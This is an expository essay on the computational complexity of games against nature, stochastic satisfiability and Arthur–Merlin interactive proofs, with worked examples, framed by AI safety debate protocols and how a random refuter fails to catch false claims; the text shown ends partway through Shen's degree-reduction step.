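# Games against nature and simple stochastic games: how hard they are, and what they say about debates with an erratic participant

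## Background: games with chance moves, and debates seen as games

In a game against nature, one player tries to win and the other, nature, picks every move by flipping coins. Christos Papadimitriou introduced these games in 1985 and proved that evaluating one is as hard as evaluating a game against a perfect opponent. In 1992 Anne Condon introduced simple stochastic games, which combine two opposing players and chance on a single board.

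Many planning problems are games of this kind. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues give two examples in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*: crossing a network whose links may fail at random before each move, and winning solitaire Mah-Jongg when the hidden tiles are in random order. The paper is mainly about debates in which one side speaks at random. Debates became of practical interest in 2018, when researchers at OpenAI proposed them as a way for people to check the answers of AI systems more capable than themselves.

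### Strategy and value

In the basic game, two players take turns, and one player's win is the other's loss. The game has perfect information, meaning that both players see every move, as in chess but not poker. The maximizer wants a particular outcome and the minimizer wants to prevent it. A game can also include chance vertices, which are positions where a random draw with known probabilities picks the next move. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) counts chance as half a player because it moves but has no goal, so a game against nature, which has one player plus chance, has one and a half players.

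A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a player's move after every possible sequence of earlier moves, including sequences that never occur. The game tree branches at each position into all the possible next moves. A strategy keeps one branch at each position where its player moves and every branch at all other positions.

The value of a game is the probability that the maximizer wins when every strategic player plays as well as possible. On a tree, we find it by starting at the ends and working back. A finished game has value 1 if the maximizer has won and 0 otherwise. A maximizer's position takes the largest value among its successors, a minimizer's position takes the smallest, and a chance vertex takes their average, weighted by probability.

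Suppose the maximizer opens with either a safe move or a sharp one. The safe move leads to a fair coin flip: heads wins, tails loses. The sharp move hands the turn to the minimizer, who can blunder the game away at once or steer it to a chance vertex where the maximizer wins one time in four. Working backwards:

- safe move: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½
- sharp move: min(1, ¼) = ¼
- the whole game: max(½, ¼) = ½

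So the maximizer should play safe and will win half the time. If the minimizer instead flips a coin between the two replies, the sharp move is worth the average of 1 and ¼, which is ⅝. It becomes the better opening, and the value of the game rises from ½ to ⅝. But a maximizer who mistakes a competent opponent for a random one and plays sharp will win only a quarter of the time.

### How hard is hard

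The backward calculation handles each position once, so it can be done by hand for seven positions but may be infeasible for a real game. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, counts as manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2^n, does not.

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. For example, to check whether 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another, a program only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

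NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 people on the network who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check such a group once it is found, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

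A problem is in coNP if its no answers have short proofs. One example is deciding whether a logical formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", is true for every setting of the variables. A single setting that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no. It is much harder to imagine a short proof that the answer is yes.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns if both sides play perfectly. A program can explore one line of play, record the result, and reuse the same memory to explore the next. The class is large because programs can reuse memory but not time, as Computational Complexity's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025) points out. This is also why PSPACE contains P, NP and coNP, since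 a program can try every candidate proof in turn in the same small space.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, then a fast method for B gives a fast method for A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The friends problem, with the size of the group as part of the input, is NP-complete, and so are tens of thousands of others. A fast method for any one of them would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

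PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. A polynomial-time method for any of them would make P equal to PSPACE, and therefore to NP as well. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, and P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026. Williams (2025) showed in *Simulating Time with Square-Root Space* that any computation of t steps can run in memory of roughly the square root of t, but claimed only "a little progress" on P versus PSPACE. Showing that a game is PSPACE-complete is therefore very strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast method exists for it.

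### Formulas as games

The standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, can be described as a game. A quantified Boolean formula is a logical formula preceded by "there exists" or "for all" for each variable. Two players, E and A, set the variables from left to right. E sets the "there exists" variables and tries to make the formula true, while A sets the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. The quantified formula is true exactly when E has a winning strategy.

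The order of the phrases matters. "For all x there exists y such that x and y differ" is true, because E moves second and can choose the opposite of whatever A chose. "There exists y such that for all x, x and y differ" is false, because A moves second and can copy E's choice. If every phrase is "there exists", A has no moves and the question is whether some setting makes the formula true, which is an ordinary NP question. If every phrase is "for all", E has no moves and the question is the coNP example from above. Both of these problems therefore reduce to the game simply by putting the right phrases in front of a plain formula.

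Deciding whether these formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, and MIT's lecture slides *PSPACE-Complete problems, Complexity as Games* give both halves of the proof. The easy half is membership in PSPACE. A program can evaluate a formula by setting the first variable to 0 and evaluating what remains, then setting it to 1 and doing the same. For "there exists", it accepts if either run succeeds, and for "for all", only if both do. With n variables this can take 2^n runs, but the program only has to store the branch it is on.

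The other half is to turn an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a short formula. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine at one moment. A machine with s bits of memory has at most about 2^s configurations, so a run that halts does so within about 2^s steps. R(k, C, D) means that the machine gets from configuration C to configuration D in at most 2^k steps. This holds if there is a midpoint M such that R(k−1, C, M) and R(k−1, M, D) both hold.

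Written this way, the formula doubles in length at every level and ends up exponentially long. Writing the smaller statement only once, with a "for all" in front of it, avoids this. The statement becomes "there exists an M such that, for each of the two halves, the machine crosses that half in at most 2^(k−1) steps." Each level now adds only about s symbols, and there are about s levels, so the whole formula has length of order s².

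This construction can be seen as a game in which two players, E and A, argue about what a computer did. E asserts that the run ends in acceptance and names the machine's state halfway through. A picks the half that looks wrong. E names the state at the midpoint of that half, and A picks again. After about s rounds, they disagree about a single step, which anyone can check.

### A short rule book and a long list of positions

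A debate of 100 yes-or-no moves has 2^100 possible transcripts, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is far too many to list. The rules for who speaks when and how the judge reads the result may still fit on a page. Such a debate is a formula-described game, which is a game of polynomial length given by a short rule or formula, whose tree of positions may be exponentially large. An explicit graph, by contrast, lists every position of the game with the moves that lead out of it.

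We measure running time relative to the length of the input, so how hard a game is depends on how it is described. If the input is the full tree, the problem is easy, because the backward calculation from the safe-or-sharp example runs in time proportional to the input. If the input is the page of rules, the same calculation on the same game takes exponential time. As Condon and colleagues remark about graphs, a description of polynomial size can represent a structure of exponential size, and problems that come with such descriptions are often PSPACE-hard, that is, at least as hard as everything in PSPACE. Papadimitriou's theorem is about games described by formulas. Condon's simple stochastic games are played on explicit graphs and are difficult for a different reason, because play can return to earlier positions and there may be no last move to work back from.

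Drawing a game as a graph does not necessarily make it explicit, because the graph may give the rules without listing every position. In the children's game of Geography, players take turns naming cities, each beginning with the last letter of the previous one, and nobody may repeat a city. One can draw this as a graph with a dot for each city and an arrow for each legal continuation. The MIT slides show that deciding who wins on an arbitrary graph of this kind is PSPACE-complete. The ban on repeats makes the problem hard, because a position consists of the current city and the set of cities already used, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of cities.

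These statements also concern families of games whose size grows without limit. Chess on the usual board is one fixed game, so an algorithm could formally solve it in constant time, though the constant is enormous.

### Debates

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other to help a human judge correctly answer questions they couldn't settle alone. They proved that, in an idealized case, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters gives the correct answer.

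Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and each debater tries to maximize their chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all possible points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through that tree, and the path is informative only because each debater had every incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

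The theorem has a short proof using quantified formulas. The debaters play E and A, and the judge substitutes their chosen values into the formula and checks whether it is true. With no statements, the judge works alone, and the debate can settle only problems in P. A single statement from one debater gives NP. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE. Long before 2018, as Condon and colleagues recount, Ashok Chandra and colleagues had shown that PSPACE consists of exactly the problems that two-player games of perfect information can settle before a polynomial-time referee who reads the whole game. Irving and colleagues put this mathematics to a new use, but they call the complexity results only analogies and leave it to experiment whether lying to a human judge is harder than refuting the lie.

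Conversely, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it. For example, two experts who disagree about who would win from a position in Go can play it out, and a spectator who knows only how to count the score can judge between them.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since proposed other protocols, doubly-efficient debate in 2023 and prover-estimator debate in 2025. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites both. For most purposes, a debate can be pictured as one participant defending a claim and a refuter arguing that it is false.

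All of this assumes that both participants play to win and play well. What changes if one of them moves at random?

The two-variable formula from earlier, "There exists y such that for all x, x and y differ", is false, and a competent A refutes it every time. If A instead chooses x by flipping a coin, E wins half the time even though the claim is false.

A Bob who plays at random can be far less likely to catch a lie in a longer debate. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over how many primes there are among the numbers of up to n bits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this for about n rounds, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Bob refutes well, Alice can do no better than tell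 the truth from the start. But suppose Bob chooses halves by coin flip, and Alice overstates the total by one and keeps the error in one half at every split. Once Bob picks a half with a correct count, Alice is safe, because she can tell the truth from then on. Bob catches her only if he picks the half with the error every time, which has probability 2^−n. For 100-bit numbers, that is less than one in 10^30.

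If Alice is the erratic participant, the debate can go wrong by rejecting true claims. She may start with the correct total but then give a random count for the first half, and Bob can win just by pointing out her mistake.

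## Proving that a game against a coin-flipping opponent is PSPACE-complete

A random opponent is easier to beat than a competent one, but Papadimitriou proved that working out how often a good player will win is in general no easier against a random opponent. His paper "Games against nature" appeared at a conference in 1983 and in a journal in 1985.

*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) presents the game against a coin-flipping opponent as a change to the two-player debates of Chandra and colleagues. The referee is the same, but the player who would argue for "no" instead tosses fair coins to write a random string on each turn. The game settles a question if the player arguing for "yes" can win with probability at least ½ when the answer is yes, but cannot when the answer is no. Papadimitriou proved that games of this kind settle exactly the problems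 in PSPACE, the same ones that two competent debaters settle.

His formal model is the stochastic Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and this one can branch either by choosing how to continue or by tossing a coin. *Alternating Choices* (2002), a textbook chapter, treats it as a special case of machines whose branching steps take a maximum, a minimum or an average. A finished run counts as 1 if it accepts the input and 0 otherwise. The values pass back up the tree of possible runs, and the machine accepts if the value at the start is above ½. This is the same backward calculation as in the safe-or-sharp game, with a computer's possible runs in place of moves.

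### Stochastic satisfiability

Most later work starts from stochastic satisfiability (SSAT), a problem about logical formulas that Papadimitriou defined in the same paper. Each formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins up to three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The maximizer sets x₁, a fair coin sets x₂, the maximizer sets x₃ after seeing how the coin fell, and so on. The answer is yes if the maximizer can make the formula true with probability at least ½.

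Take the formula

(x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄).

The maximizer sets x₁ and x₃, and coins set x₂ and x₄. The first two clauses together require x₂ and x₃ to differ. The maximizer sees x₂ before setting x₃, so the right move there is always the opposite of x₂. That leaves four cases:

- x₁ true, x₂ false: every clause holds whatever x₄ turns out to be, so the value is 1.
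- x₁ true, x₂ true: the last clause fails unless x₄ is true, so the value is ½.
- x₁ false, x₂ false: the third clause fails unless x₄ is true, so the value is ½.
- x₁ false, x₂ true: the third clause again depends on x₄, so the value is ½.

Setting x₁ true is therefore worth (1 + ½)/2 = ¾, and setting it false is worth ½, so the value of the game is ¾ and the answer is yes. If a competent opponent replaced the coins and set x₂ and x₄, the maximizer would always lose, because making x₂ true and x₄ false makes a clause false whatever x₁ is.

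Feigenbaum defines the threshold as "at least ½", whereas Condon and colleagues and *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (2022) use "greater than ½". The problem is PSPACE-complete under both definitions, though the hardness proof needs a small adjustment for the second.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

*Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) gives the usual backward calculation of an SSAT formula's value as a recursion on the variables. The recursion sets the first remaining variable to false and then to true, and takes the larger of the two resulting values if the maximizer chooses the variable, or their average if a coin sets it. If the coin is biased and gives "true" with probability p, the average weights the value for true by p and the value for false by 1 − p.

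As with quantified formulas, a program can work depth first and reuse the same memory for each branch. For SSAT, it stores fractions instead of "true" or "false". With m fair coins, every value is a multiple of 2^−m and fits in m + 1 bits. For 100 variables, half of them coins, the program stores one such number and the current setting at each level, which takes about 5,200 bits in all, or less than a kilobyte. The tree has 2^100 leaves, however, and the running time may be of that order.

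The argument also covers any game against nature with a polynomial-time referee, because the program can run the referee at the end of each line of play and then clear the memory it used. It covers games with both a competent opponent and coins too, since computing a minimum takes no more memory than computing a maximum. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) draws on formulas with this mix of "there exists", "for all" and chance variables to solve two-player games that involve luck.

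### From "for all" to a coin

The remaining step is to show that SSAT is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete, even when every clause has three literals, so it is enough to translate those formulas into SSAT in polynomial time.

The reduction starts with a quantified formula. A fair coin sets each "for all" variable, and the maximizer sets each "there exists" variable. The formula is true exactly when the value of this game is 1, which can be shown by working backward from the final positions. The maximum of two probabilities is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1, which matches "there exists". Their average is 1 exactly when both are 1, which matches "for all". So a position has value 1 if player E could win from it against a competent A, and a value below 1 if not.

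If the quantified formula is false and has m "for all" variables, the value of the game against coins is at most 1 − 2^−m. For any plan the maximizer adopts, A has at least one sequence of m settings that defeats it. The coins produce that sequence with probability 2^−m, so the maximizer loses at least that often. The formula worked out above is false when a competent opponent sets x₂ and x₄. When two coins set them instead, its value is 1 − 2^−2 = ¾, which equals the bound.

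The translation is still unfinished, because in that example the quantified formula is false, yet the SSAT answer is yes, since ¾ is above the threshold. Adding one more coin, z, fixes this by making the maximizer lose half the time, whatever the other variables are. If the old formula is φ, the new one is "z and φ", and if the old value was v, the new value is v/2, which is at least ½ exactly when v = 1. In the example, the value drops from ¾ to ⅜, and the answer correctly becomes no.

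The quantified formula still needs a small adjustment, because it may have several "for all" variables in a row and SSAT requires choices and coins to alternate strictly. Condon and colleagues deal with a similar problem by inserting extra variables that appear in no clause. Doing the same here doesn't change the value, and the translation still takes polynomial time. A fast method for SSAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

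With the strict threshold, "z and φ" is no use, because its value can never exceed ½. Instead of losing outright when z comes up false, the maximizer can be given a very small chance: m further coins, and a win only if all of them come up true. The value is then

½ × v + ½ × 2^−m.

If the quantified formula is true, v = 1 and the total is ½ + 2^−(m+1), just over the threshold. If it is false, v is at most 1 − 2^−m and the total is at most ½. To write this as a formula, we add "or not z" to each clause of φ, which can leave a clause with four literals. We can split such a clause in two with an extra variable that the maximizer sets last. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "(a or b or y) and (not y or c or d)".

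The proof depends on asking whether the value reaches 1. To be certain of winning, the maximizer has to prepare for every way the coins might fall, as if they were a competent opponent. Asking whether the value is above 0 would be much easier. A maximum or an average of probabilities is positive as soon as one of them is, so the maximizer has some chance of winning exactly when some setting of the variables, including those set by coin flips, makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is an NP problem.

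### One loss in 2^m plays

The quantified formula "for all x₁, …, x_m, at least one of them is true" is false, since A can make them all false. If coin flips set the variables instead, at least one is true with probability 1 − 2^−m. When m is 100, the chance of seeing even one loss in a million plays is less than 1 in 10^24.

Papadimitriou's theorem is therefore about exact values. The proof shows that it is hard to tell a game the maximizer always wins from one the maximizer may lose once in 2^m plays. It leaves open whether estimating the value to within one per cent is also hard.

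Shifting the threshold to ½ does not make the difference any easier to observe. *Stochastic Choices* (2002), the chapter that follows *Alternating Choices* in the textbook, shows that an event with probability at least ½ + e will be the majority outcome in 2t + 1 independent trials with probability greater than 1 − ½(1 − 4e²)^t. In the strict version of SSAT above, a true formula has e = 2^−(m+1), so 4e² is 4^−m. With only m = 20 coins, this bound needs about 1.5 trillion plays to guarantee the right majority three times in four. Each play also needs a maximizer who already knows the best strategy, which is itself hard to compute.

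The same arithmetic applies to the prime-counting debate, in which a random refuter almost never caught Alice's false total. Replacing a competent refuter with a random one in this way preserves the complexity class but leaves the judge almost unable to tell true claims from false ones. Interactive proofs later restored this ability by changing what the random player asks.

### What the maximizer knows when choosing

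In SSAT the maximizer reacts to each coin before making the next choice. Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, compares this with simpler arrangements of the same variables. They lead to different complexity classes, and for the four-variable formula above they also lead to different values:

| Who sets the variables | Value of the example | General problem |
|---|---|---|
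| The maximizer sets all four | 1 | SAT, NP-complete |
| Coins set all four | 5/16 | MAJSAT, PP-complete |
| The maximizer sets x₁ and x₃, then coins set x₂ and x₄ | ½ | E-MAJSAT, NP^PP-complete |
| The maximizer and coins take turns | ¾ | SSAT, PSPACE-complete |
| The maximizer and a competent opponent take turns | 0 | Quantified formulas, PSPACE-complete |

In MAJSAT the player has no choices to make. The problem is to determine whether at least half of all settings make the formula true. In the example only 5 of the 16 do, so the answer is no. Littman defines the class PP, for probabilistic polynomial time, as the problems that reduce to MAJSAT. MAJSAT is as hard as counting the satisfying settings, because a method for solving it with an adjustable threshold could find their exact number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

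*Stochastic Choices* also adds a coin to prove that PP contains NP. A machine tosses the coin first, then accepts on heads and checks a randomly chosen candidate proof on tails. It accepts with probability above ½ if any candidate works, and exactly ½ if none does. The extra coin raises the value here so that any chance of success is enough, whereas in the hardness proof for SSAT it lowered the value so that only a guaranteed win reached the threshold.

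In E-MAJSAT, all the choices come before all the coin flips. Littman takes the problem from a 1998 paper he wrote with Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk. In the example, the maximizer must now set x₃ before seeing x₂ and can make them differ only half the time, so the value falls from ¾ to ½. In the notation NP^PP, NP refers to guessing the choices and PP to the calculation that then checks how often they succeed.

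A list of fixed choices is short enough to guess. A complete strategy for SSAT has to give a reply to every sequence of coin flips so far, and with 50 coins there are more than 10^15 sequences. It may be impossible to write the strategy down in polynomial space, even though a program can find its value in that much space by working through one branch at a time.

These distinctions are familiar in planning. Calculating how likely a given plan is to succeed is a PP problem. Finding the best plan of limited size is NP^PP-complete, and finding the best way to react to events over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Littman, Majercik and Pitassi, 2001) develops the connection with planning and with belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another.

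Hiding some of the coins from the maximizer can also make the problem harder. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* lets each choice depend on only some of the earlier coins, which raises the problem's complexity to NEXPTIME, the class in which a yes answer may need a proof of exponential length. The PSPACE result relies on the maximizer seeing every coin. When some are hidden, the backward calculation no longer works, because two positions that look the same to the maximizer must receive the same move, so a program cannot evaluate them separately.

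In practice, a solver may not need to examine every position. Littman wrote one that computes the value recursively but skips branches that cannot change the answer. Suppose it starts the example with x₁ true and x₂ false. That position has value 1 and half the weight in the average, so setting x₁ true is worth at least ½, and the solver can answer yes without examining any other position. Branches are easier to skip at a choice than at a coin flip, because one good option settles a choice, while both outcomes of a flip usually affect the answer.

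Littman tried the solver on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables, varying the number of clauses and the threshold. At the most difficult settings, SAT took the least work, followed by E-MAJSAT, SSAT and MAJSAT. MAJSAT took the most work even though its complexity class is contained in those of E-MAJSAT and SSAT. Littman suggests this is probably because variables set by coin flips are harder for the solver to skip, and MAJSAT has no other kind. But 20 variables have only about a million possible assignments, and random formulas may be very different from real planning problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the work grows. Littman and colleagues concluded in 2001 that much of what researchers had learned about solving SAT carries over to SSAT, despite the large gap between their complexity classes.

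### Networks, colourings and Minesweeper

Papadimitriou's examples included the network with failing links, which he called dynamic graph reliability. The links are one-way, and the probability that a link fails before the next move depends on the link and on the traveller's location. The question is whether some strategy reaches the destination with probability at least ½. A position consists of the traveller's location and the set of links that have already failed, so even a small network can have exponentially many positions, which is also what made Geography hard.

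Condon and colleagues encode a formula as a network. The traveller first passes through a chain of diamonds, one for each variable, taking the "true" or "false" side of each. Both sides are open if the variable belongs to the maximizer, but if it belongs to a coin, the link to the "true" side fails half the time. Taking one side of a diamond causes all later links for the opposite literal to fail. Condon and colleagues ensure that no clause contains the negation of a coin variable, so the traveller gains nothing by refusing an open "true" side.

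The last diamond leads to parallel corridors, one for each clause. Each is open with probability 1 divided by the number of clauses. If exactly one is open, the traveller gets through only if the variables satisfy its clause. If two or more are open, a detour always gets the traveller through, and if none is, the traveller is stuck. For a large formula, the chance of success is about 1 − 2/e + f/e, where e is 2.718… and f is the fraction of satisfied clauses. This is 63% when every clause is satisfied and falls as more of them fail. The traveller's best strategy is therefore the maximizer's best strategy for satisfying as many clauses as possible on average.

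Papadimitriou also reduced SSAT to a control problem he called the dynamic Markov process. Each decision has a cost and changes the probabilities of moving between states, and the question is whether the expected cost of getting from the first state to the last can be kept within a budget.

Condon and colleagues treat a colouring game in a similar way. Hans Bodlaender had studied the two-player version because of its links to scheduling. The players colour the points of a graph in a fixed order, and two points joined by a line may not share a colour. In the random version, one player chooses uniformly at random from the legal colours, and the other wins if every point receives a colour. The reduction from SSAT uses three colours, which we can call true, false and blank. For each variable, lines force either the variable or its negation to be coloured true and the other false. If the random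 player colours that pair, the variable's value is decided by a fair coin flip.

Each clause has n points of its own, where n is the number of variables. If the clause is true, the lines force all of them to be blank. If it is false, the random player colours each one blank or true with equal probability. The last point in the order can take only the colour true, and only if no clause point has taken it. A false clause therefore goes undetected only if all n of its points are coloured blank, which has probability 2^−n, so the chance of winning the colouring game is almost exactly the value of the SSAT formula. The construction uses n points per clause because with only one, a false clause would go undetected half the time.

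*The computational complexity of Minesweeper* (2012) also replaces "for all" with chance in a proof. In Minesweeper, a computer puzzle, the player uncovers squares while trying to avoid hidden mines, and sometimes has to guess. The paper proves that the game is PSPACE-complete if the probability of winning may be vanishingly small. That condition makes the theorem less relevant to ordinary players, who are rarely interested in boards that almost nobody could win.

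The hardness proof in *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* turns an SSAT formula into a game on a graph. A player and chance first take turns setting the variables, and the game has exactly the same value as the formula. SSAT also translates into planning problems in which the planner cannot observe everything and has a fixed number of steps. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Salmon shows how to convert between these planning problems, SSAT and quantified formulas in polynomial time.

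Researchers have also tried to reduce the exponential running time. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (Drucker, 2020) considers games in which a player's choices alternate with fair random moves and the payoff can be any number from 0 to 1. Its algorithm estimates the game's value under optimal play but still takes exponential time.

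## Making random challenges catch false claims

A refuter who moves at random is likely to expose a false claim only if most moves would expose it. Papadimitriou's games don't guarantee this. In some of them, only one of the 2^m possible sequences of coin flips defeats a false claim. In 1985 László Babai introduced games against nature in which a false claim must lose most of the time. By 1990 researchers had found such a game for every problem in PSPACE.

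### A promised gap

Babai called these Arthur–Merlin games. Merlin, a wizard who can compute anything, wants to convince the sceptical King Arthur that a claim is true. They take turns writing strings, with Merlin choosing the best string available and Arthur choosing his by flipping coins. A polynomial-time referee then reads everything and names the winner. Babai and Moran (1988) explain in *Arthur-Merlin Games* that this is a game against nature with the added condition that, for every input, Merlin's chance of winning under best play must be either above 2/3 or below 1/3.

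Papadimitriou's threshold of ½ has no gap around it. In an Arthur–Merlin game, the values for true and false claims always differ by more than 1/3, and the game's designer has to prove that no input has a value in between.

Because of this gap, repeating the game reduces the chance of a wrong result. Arthur and Merlin can play on k boards at once, and the referee declares Merlin the winner if he wins on more than half of them. Babai and Moran show that the chance of a wrong result is then below 0.943^k, which is under 0.3% for 100 boards and less than 1 in 10^25 for 1,000.

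Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate random challenges with a taste test. Marla says she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups in random order, and she has to say which is which. If she can't tell them apart, she passes one round half the time and 50 rounds in a row less than once in 10^15 attempts.

The taste test works only if Marla can't see how Arthur's coin fell. In an Arthur–Merlin game, Merlin sees each flip as soon as Arthur makes it, just as the maximizer does in SSAT. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff independently proposed a version with hidden coins, which they called an interactive proof. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser then showed that hiding the coins adds very little, because any such proof can be replaced by an Arthur–Merlin game with at most two more moves.

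In the 1980s the promise of a gap looked like a severe restriction. Babai and Moran wrote that games without it give "substantially more powerful complexity classes", and thought it plausible that even long Arthur–Merlin games could not settle every problem in coNP. There is good evidence that they were right about games with a fixed number of moves. Babai had proved that any fixed number of moves can be cut to two, a random string from Arthur and a reply from Merlin. Arthur flips his coins first for many copies of the game, and Merlin must make the same move in all of them, so seeing the coins early helps him in only a few. If two-move games covered coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to finitely many levels. Most complexity theorists believe that this sequence of classes between NP and PSPACE has infinitely many.

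For games whose length grows with the input, the guess was wrong. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, found interactive proofs for the polynomial hierarchy, including coNP. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, used their method to find them for all of PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, so the equation in Shamir's title means that the gap is always available. Every problem in PSPACE has a game against nature that Merlin is certain to win if the claim is true and very unlikely to win if it is false.

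### From formulas to polynomials

In the prime-counting debate, a random refuter did badly because each round offered only two challenges, the lower half and the upper half, and Alice could make one of them harmless. The new method gives the refuter an enormous number of challenges, only a few of which are harmless.

The method translates logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Multiplying the polynomials for all the clauses of a formula gives a polynomial that equals 1 when the variables satisfy the formula and 0 when they don't. Its sum over all settings of the variables is therefore the number of settings that satisfy the formula. To show that a formula is never true, which is a coNP claim, Merlin has to show that this sum is 0.

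A polynomial also has values at 2, 57 and every other number, where the original formula has no meaning. Arthur takes his challenges from these extra points. To keep the numbers short, the players do their arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d of the p possible values. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. So if Merlin sends a wrong polynomial of low degree, it differs from the right one at almost every value.

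### The sum-check protocol by hand

Take g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The protocol works for any polynomial that the referee can evaluate, including this one, which isn't the translation of a formula. Across the eight ways to set the variables to 0 or 1, x₁x₂ equals 1 twice and x₃ equals 1 four times, so the true sum is 6. Suppose Merlin claims that it is 7.

Arthur could add up the values for all eight settings himself, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100 settings. Instead, Merlin has to leave the first variable as X, sum over the other two, and send the resulting polynomial. The correct polynomial is 2X + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, so sending it would expose Merlin's false claim. He needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, such as 3X + 2.

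Arthur now picks a number r₁ from 0 to 100 at random and puts it in place of x₁. Merlin's message commits him to the claim that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, x₃) over the remaining variables is 3r₁ + 2. The true sum is 2r₁ + 2, and the two are equal only when r₁ = 0. After any other challenge, Merlin is left with another false claim, this time about a sum with one variable fewer. Here is one possible run:

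| Round | Merlin's claim | True value | Honest polynomial | Merlin's polynomial | Arthur's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 2X + 2 | 3X + 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 20X + 1 | 30X + 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 81 | X + 40 | 41X + 40 | 7 |

Each of Merlin's polynomials passes the referee's test, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to his current claim modulo 101. After the third challenge, he is committed to g(10, 4, 7) = 24. The referee computes the actual value, 10 × 4 + 7 = 47, and Merlin loses because it doesn't match his claim.

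Merlin escapes if Arthur picks a point where the false and honest polynomials agree, because the remaining claim is then true and he can defend it honestly. Each of the three rounds has at most one such point, so his chance of winning is at most 3/101. In the run above he always made the polynomials agree at 0, which is the best he can do and gives him a chance of 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.9%. If Arthur could pick only 0 or 1, like a refuter choosing between two halves, the same lies would succeed seven times out of eight.

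Arora and Barak use one fewer challenge by having Arthur add up the last two values himself, which would reduce the bound here to 2/101. They prove that with n variables and degree d, Arthur catches a false claim with probability at least (1 − d/p)^n. A formula with 100 variables and 400 three-literal clauses gives a polynomial of degree at most 1,200. If p is larger than 2^100, Arthur accepts a false count with probability below 1 in 10^25.

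### Adding "for all"

The sum-check protocol deals with counting. To cover all of PSPACE, Merlin must also prove quantified formulas, in which "there exists" and "for all" alternate. In Arora and Barak's version, "there exists y" becomes the sum of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "for all y" becomes their product. The sum is positive if either value is positive, and the product only if both are, so the formula is true exactly when the final number is greater than 0.

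The two players could then proceed as before, with the referee multiplying Merlin's two values at each "for all" instead of adding them. But each multiplication can double the degree. After 50 multiplications, the degree may be 2^50, or about 10^15, which would make the polynomial too long to send.

Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, any power of a variable can be replaced by the variable itself without changing the values at 0 and 1. Lund and colleagues credit Shamir with keeping the degree low by adding dummy variables, and a researcher named Shen with a simpler operation that does the same job. Shen's operation replaces p(x) with

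x × p(1) + (1 − x) × p(0),

which is the straight line through the same two values. For example, it turns x³ + 2x into 3x.

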